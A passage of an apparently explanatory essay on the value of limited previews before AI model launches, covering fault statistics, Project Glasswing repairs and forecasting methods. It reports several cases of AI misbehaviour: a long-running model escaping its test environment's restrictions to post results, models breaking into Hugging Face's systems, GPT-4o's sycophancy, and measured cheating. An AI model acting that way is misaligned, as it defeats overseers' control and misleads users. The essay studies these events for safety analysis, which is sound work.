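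On these assumptions, a developer that shortens the preview from 60 days to one gives up nearly all of the benefit. But the benefit depends on the number of sessions, so a one-day preview with 600,000 sessions would have the same 45% chance of revealing the fault. Faster repairs would help even more, because a developer that could fix the model in one day would have about 200 cases even without a preview. This is an argument for being able to withdraw a model quickly, which a developer can do only if it hosts the model.

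A preview works much better against common faults than rare ones. If the fault were ten times as common, the 60-day preview would almost certainly reveal it and prevent nearly 8,000 cases. If it were ten times as rare, the preview would have a 6% chance of revealing it and would prevent about five cases. However, ordinary testing is also more likely to catch common faults.

A preview that reveals no faults can still miss rare ones. If a particular fault never appears in 600,000 preview sessions, the developer can be 95% confident only that it occurs less than about once in 200,000 sessions. At 100 million sessions a day after release, users could still encounter it up to 500 times daily.

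### Faults that need time or skill

Some faults appear only after a model has been running for a while. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions of its test environment so it could post its results publicly, whereas earlier models had given up. A thousand people giving the model ten-minute tasks would probably never have seen this.

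OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. All three premises held in this case, but it happened inside the company, so it did not lengthen any preview interval.

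Limiting a model to a small group of users does not always limit the harm, though, because a model that can act on the internet by itself can affect many people even if few use it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still in testing, and the public had no access to them.

Misuse can take months to develop because people first have to work out what a model is good for. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers in 2020, it prepared mainly for political disinformation. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles,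 but a pilot study showed that the limit did little to prevent violations. A week with many more users probably would not have taught the company the same things.

Other faults are found only when an expert looks in the right place. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, although other testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. The same testers might have missed that method even with another month, but different testers might have found it in a few days.

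### A warning that OpenAI overruled

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. It did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to launch.

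OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Friday. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and that night OpenAI changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This case counts against two of the premises. The small trial missed the fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A longer trial with the same measurements could have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. The experts noticed something, but the company launched anyway. A preview therefore protects the public only if the developer collects the right information and is willing to delay the launch because of it.

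OpenAI later said that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. Because a short trial had missed a fault, it also planned more previews, in which interested users could try some models early and comment on them.

### Testing without preview users

A developer might learn much of this without giving anyone early access. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method they tried at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the results to predict how often each would occur after release.

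The study applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from four launches of GPT-5-series models. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. The conversations' realism also helped, because the models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in ordinary use.

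The method has some serious gaps. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It predicted 1.7 cases of one form of cheating per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not accurately reproduce the model's tools, such as access to outside systems. The researchers set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one reply in 33,000, and the fault in the example above is 30 times rarer.

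Forecasts can extend to rarer events. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, started from the problem that a model may behave well in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimated, for each of several hundred requests, the probability *p* that the model would give a particular harmful answer. They converted each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest requests, the scores follow a nearly straight line,

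log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where one request in *n* scores above *ψ*. The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extended the line to much larger values of *n*. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can distinguish a negligible risk from an alarming one. But testers have to know which behavior to look for, and in April 2025 nobody at OpenAI was measuring flattery. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, wrote that some "unknown unknowns" appear only under the full range of real use. Simulated launches can replace mainly the part of a preview that measures how often known faults occur in ordinary conversations.

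### Repairs by Glasswing partners

Project Glasswing's partners looked for flaws in ordinary software, not in the model. Their results show what people can do with two months of early access.

After 45 days, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The Firefox result is the best evidence that partners used the time well, because Mozilla controls the code and had already fixed the flaws.

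Progress was slower with open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. But by 22 May, maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 reported flaws of all severities in 281 projects, and repairs for 97 of those flaws.

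Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and the true average is higher if that figure covers only completed repairs. GPT-5.6's 13-day preview was shorter than the average repair. The 63 days between Glasswing's announcement and Fable 5's launch were also fewer than the 90 days the industry usually gives maintainers before a flaw becomes public. A maintainer who received a report on the day of the announcement would have had until 6 July, almost four weeks after the launch. However, Fable 5's safeguards blocked most hacking requests, so its launch did not end the defenders' head start.

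Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but outsiders can't check its totals until it publishes more.

A later count was only slightly more encouraging. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public records nearly five months after the project began. Anthropic had by then identified 26,153 possible flaws. Its ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. The higher number is about a sixth of the roughly 2,500 flaws that had reached maintainers. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

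Some of the searching found little. Of five reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one was a real vulnerability, one was a harmless bug and three were false alarms. Other previews also produced few known findings. OpenAI monitored GPT-2 for misuse and found no actual cases. It named nothing it had learned from the 114 days that developers queued for GPT-4, and there is no sign that it used the queue to look for anything.

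Repairs also have to reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that an openly available model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. More time with a model is therefore of limited use to defenders who already know of more flaws than they can repair. More people to check reports and write fixes would help them more.

### The case for early wide release

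OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump. Developers could then only practise for it by treating weaker systems with unusual caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. It thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". On this view, early release also gives society time to adapt and lets more people benefit.

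The argument is strong for mild faults that a developer can fix quickly. In the example, the public would encounter the fault about 100 times a day, while preview users would encounter it once every 100 days. The developer would therefore learn far more from a public launch, with little harm done if the fault only wastes someone's afternoon. But if the fault helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the harm is much too great to justify learning about it from the public.

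Supporters of wide release also object to letting a few companies decide who may use the best models. OpenAI wrote that a good future can't be one in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability". Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic was working on a formal programme to decide who would get its less restricted models, but had given no date.

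Iterative deployment doesn't require same-day launches, though. A limited preview is also a deployment, and OpenAI counted the restricted internal use of its long-running model in 2026 as an example of the approach. Its statement also allows for limiting some future models to trusted users. By May 2026 the company was doing so with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions that only vetted defenders could use, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) described the limits on Astra as a change in OpenAI's launch strategy, made as the potential for misuse grew, especially after the July break-in.

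Much of the disagreement depends on how much a new model differs from the last one. When ability jumps sharply, experience with the old model is less relevant, so a preview is more valuable.

### Whom a delay holds back

Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Commey put this idea into a mathematical model of welfare, meaning benefits to society minus harms. It includes sophisticated attackers such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders in many separate organisations.

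Sophisticated attackers and defenders both look for substitutes while access is restricted. If group *i* finds them at a constant rate of *λ*ᵢ a year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is exp(−*λ*ᵢ*t*). Releasing the withheld model at that point adds an expected

*q*ᵢ exp(−*λ*ᵢ*t*)

to the group's abilities, where *q*ᵢ is how much the model would help a group that has no substitute.

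In Commey's illustrative example, sophisticated attackers take an average of about 1.05 years to find a substitute for the restricted model, and defenders take 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, 39% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it then would help the defenders more. But it would help opportunistic attackers most, because few of them would have found a substitute. Restriction can still be worthwhile if those attackers would do enough harm.

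Defenders with early access gain a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. For a preview of *τ* years, the probability is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp[−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*]),

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and *λ* the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes. The table applies the formula to three preview lengths. The middle column uses Commey's values, with an average of 146 days for protection and 384 for a substitute. The last column assumes two weeks for protection, as in Anthropic's figure for repairs, and six months for a substitute.

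| Preview | Success with Commey's values | Success with faster repairs and substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.7% | 7% |
| 13 days | 8% | 59% |
| 63 days | 33% | 92% |

The speed of repairs matters about as much as the length of the preview. A 13-day preview is more useful to defenders who need two weeks for repairs than a 63-day preview is to those who need five months. The last column is probably too optimistic, because many of Glasswing's reports were still waiting for a repair. The formula also assumes that attackers get the ability on the day of public release, which is reasonable for published weights but less so for a hosted model with working safeguards.

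Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. Permanent restriction's share rose to 32% when Commey widened the range of assumptions and fell to 8% when the range was narrower. The comparison can't show whether Anthropic should have held back Mythos Preview, but it does show what to measure to find out, such as the time between getting a model and having protection in place.

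### How soon open models catch up

Attackers can sometimes get a substitute by downloading an open-weight model. Since January 2026, the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. The Decoder reported that in one set of tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking was six to seven months. The two organisations used different methods, so their figures don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

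A 63-day wait is between about a third and a half of the lag that the British institute measured. A wait of 180 days, the median for 2019–2022, would now last for most of that lag or longer. Very long previews therefore offer less protection than they once did against attackers who can use open models. But not every attacker can use them immediately. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, although an attacker might rent access from a company that hosts it. A long preview could also lengthen the lag, because developers of open models can't train on a closed model's answers without access to it.

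Closed competitors can catch up faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios reported that security tests found GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. Without the safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5, Anthropic's caution would have protected the public for little more than two weeks.

### Past intervals as a base rate

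A base rate is how often something happened in similar past cases. Someone forecasting when a model will become generally available needs one base rate for whether there will be a limited preview and another for how long it will last.

Half of the 20 launches compared earlier had a preview, but that sample over-represents famous and disputed models. Of the 14 flagship models that Anthropic and OpenAI released from January to 22 September 2026, perhaps only three (21%) had one. That share is a better starting estimate for an ordinary new model from either company. The estimate should be higher if the developer describes unusual hacking ability or says that a government review is still under way.

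The length of a preview is harder to forecast. Of the ten previews in the comparison, two ended within 30 days, both among the three from 2026. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a small sample never gives a forecast of 0% or 100%. Applied to all ten previews, it gives (2 + 1)/(10 + 2), or a 25% chance that the next one will end within 30 days. Applied only to the three from 2026, it gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%. The recent previews are more relevant, but three is a very small sample, so a sensible forecast lies between 25% and 60%.

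Once a preview has begun, the forecaster can update on how long it has lasted. Eight of the ten previews lasted more than two weeks. Seven of these opened to the public, none before day 86. The eighth, Mythos Preview, was still closed after 242 days. If a new preview is still closed after three weeks, a wait of several months becomes much more likely. But the seven that opened all began before 2026, when developers faced different competitors and no government reviews of this kind.

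A published condition for ending a preview usually predicts the release date better than the base rate does. OpenAI said GPT-4.5 would reach the Plus plan after a delivery of chips, and subscribers had it within six days. Vague promises are less useful. Google promised Bard to the public "in the coming weeks" and took 93 days, while OpenAI used the same words for GPT-5.6 and took 13 days.

The wording of a forecasting question can also matter more than the data. A forecast about Mythos Preview itself would still be unresolved in December 2026, even though the public got Fable 5 after 63 days, so the question has to specify whether a successor counts. It should also specify whether access has to last, because the public's initial access to Fable 5 did not.

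Past intervals are most misleading when people use them to predict how much testing a model will get, because much of the testing can happen before the announcement, as it probably did with Astra. To predict the amount of testing, forecasters would need to know how long past evaluations lasted, which developers seldom disclose.
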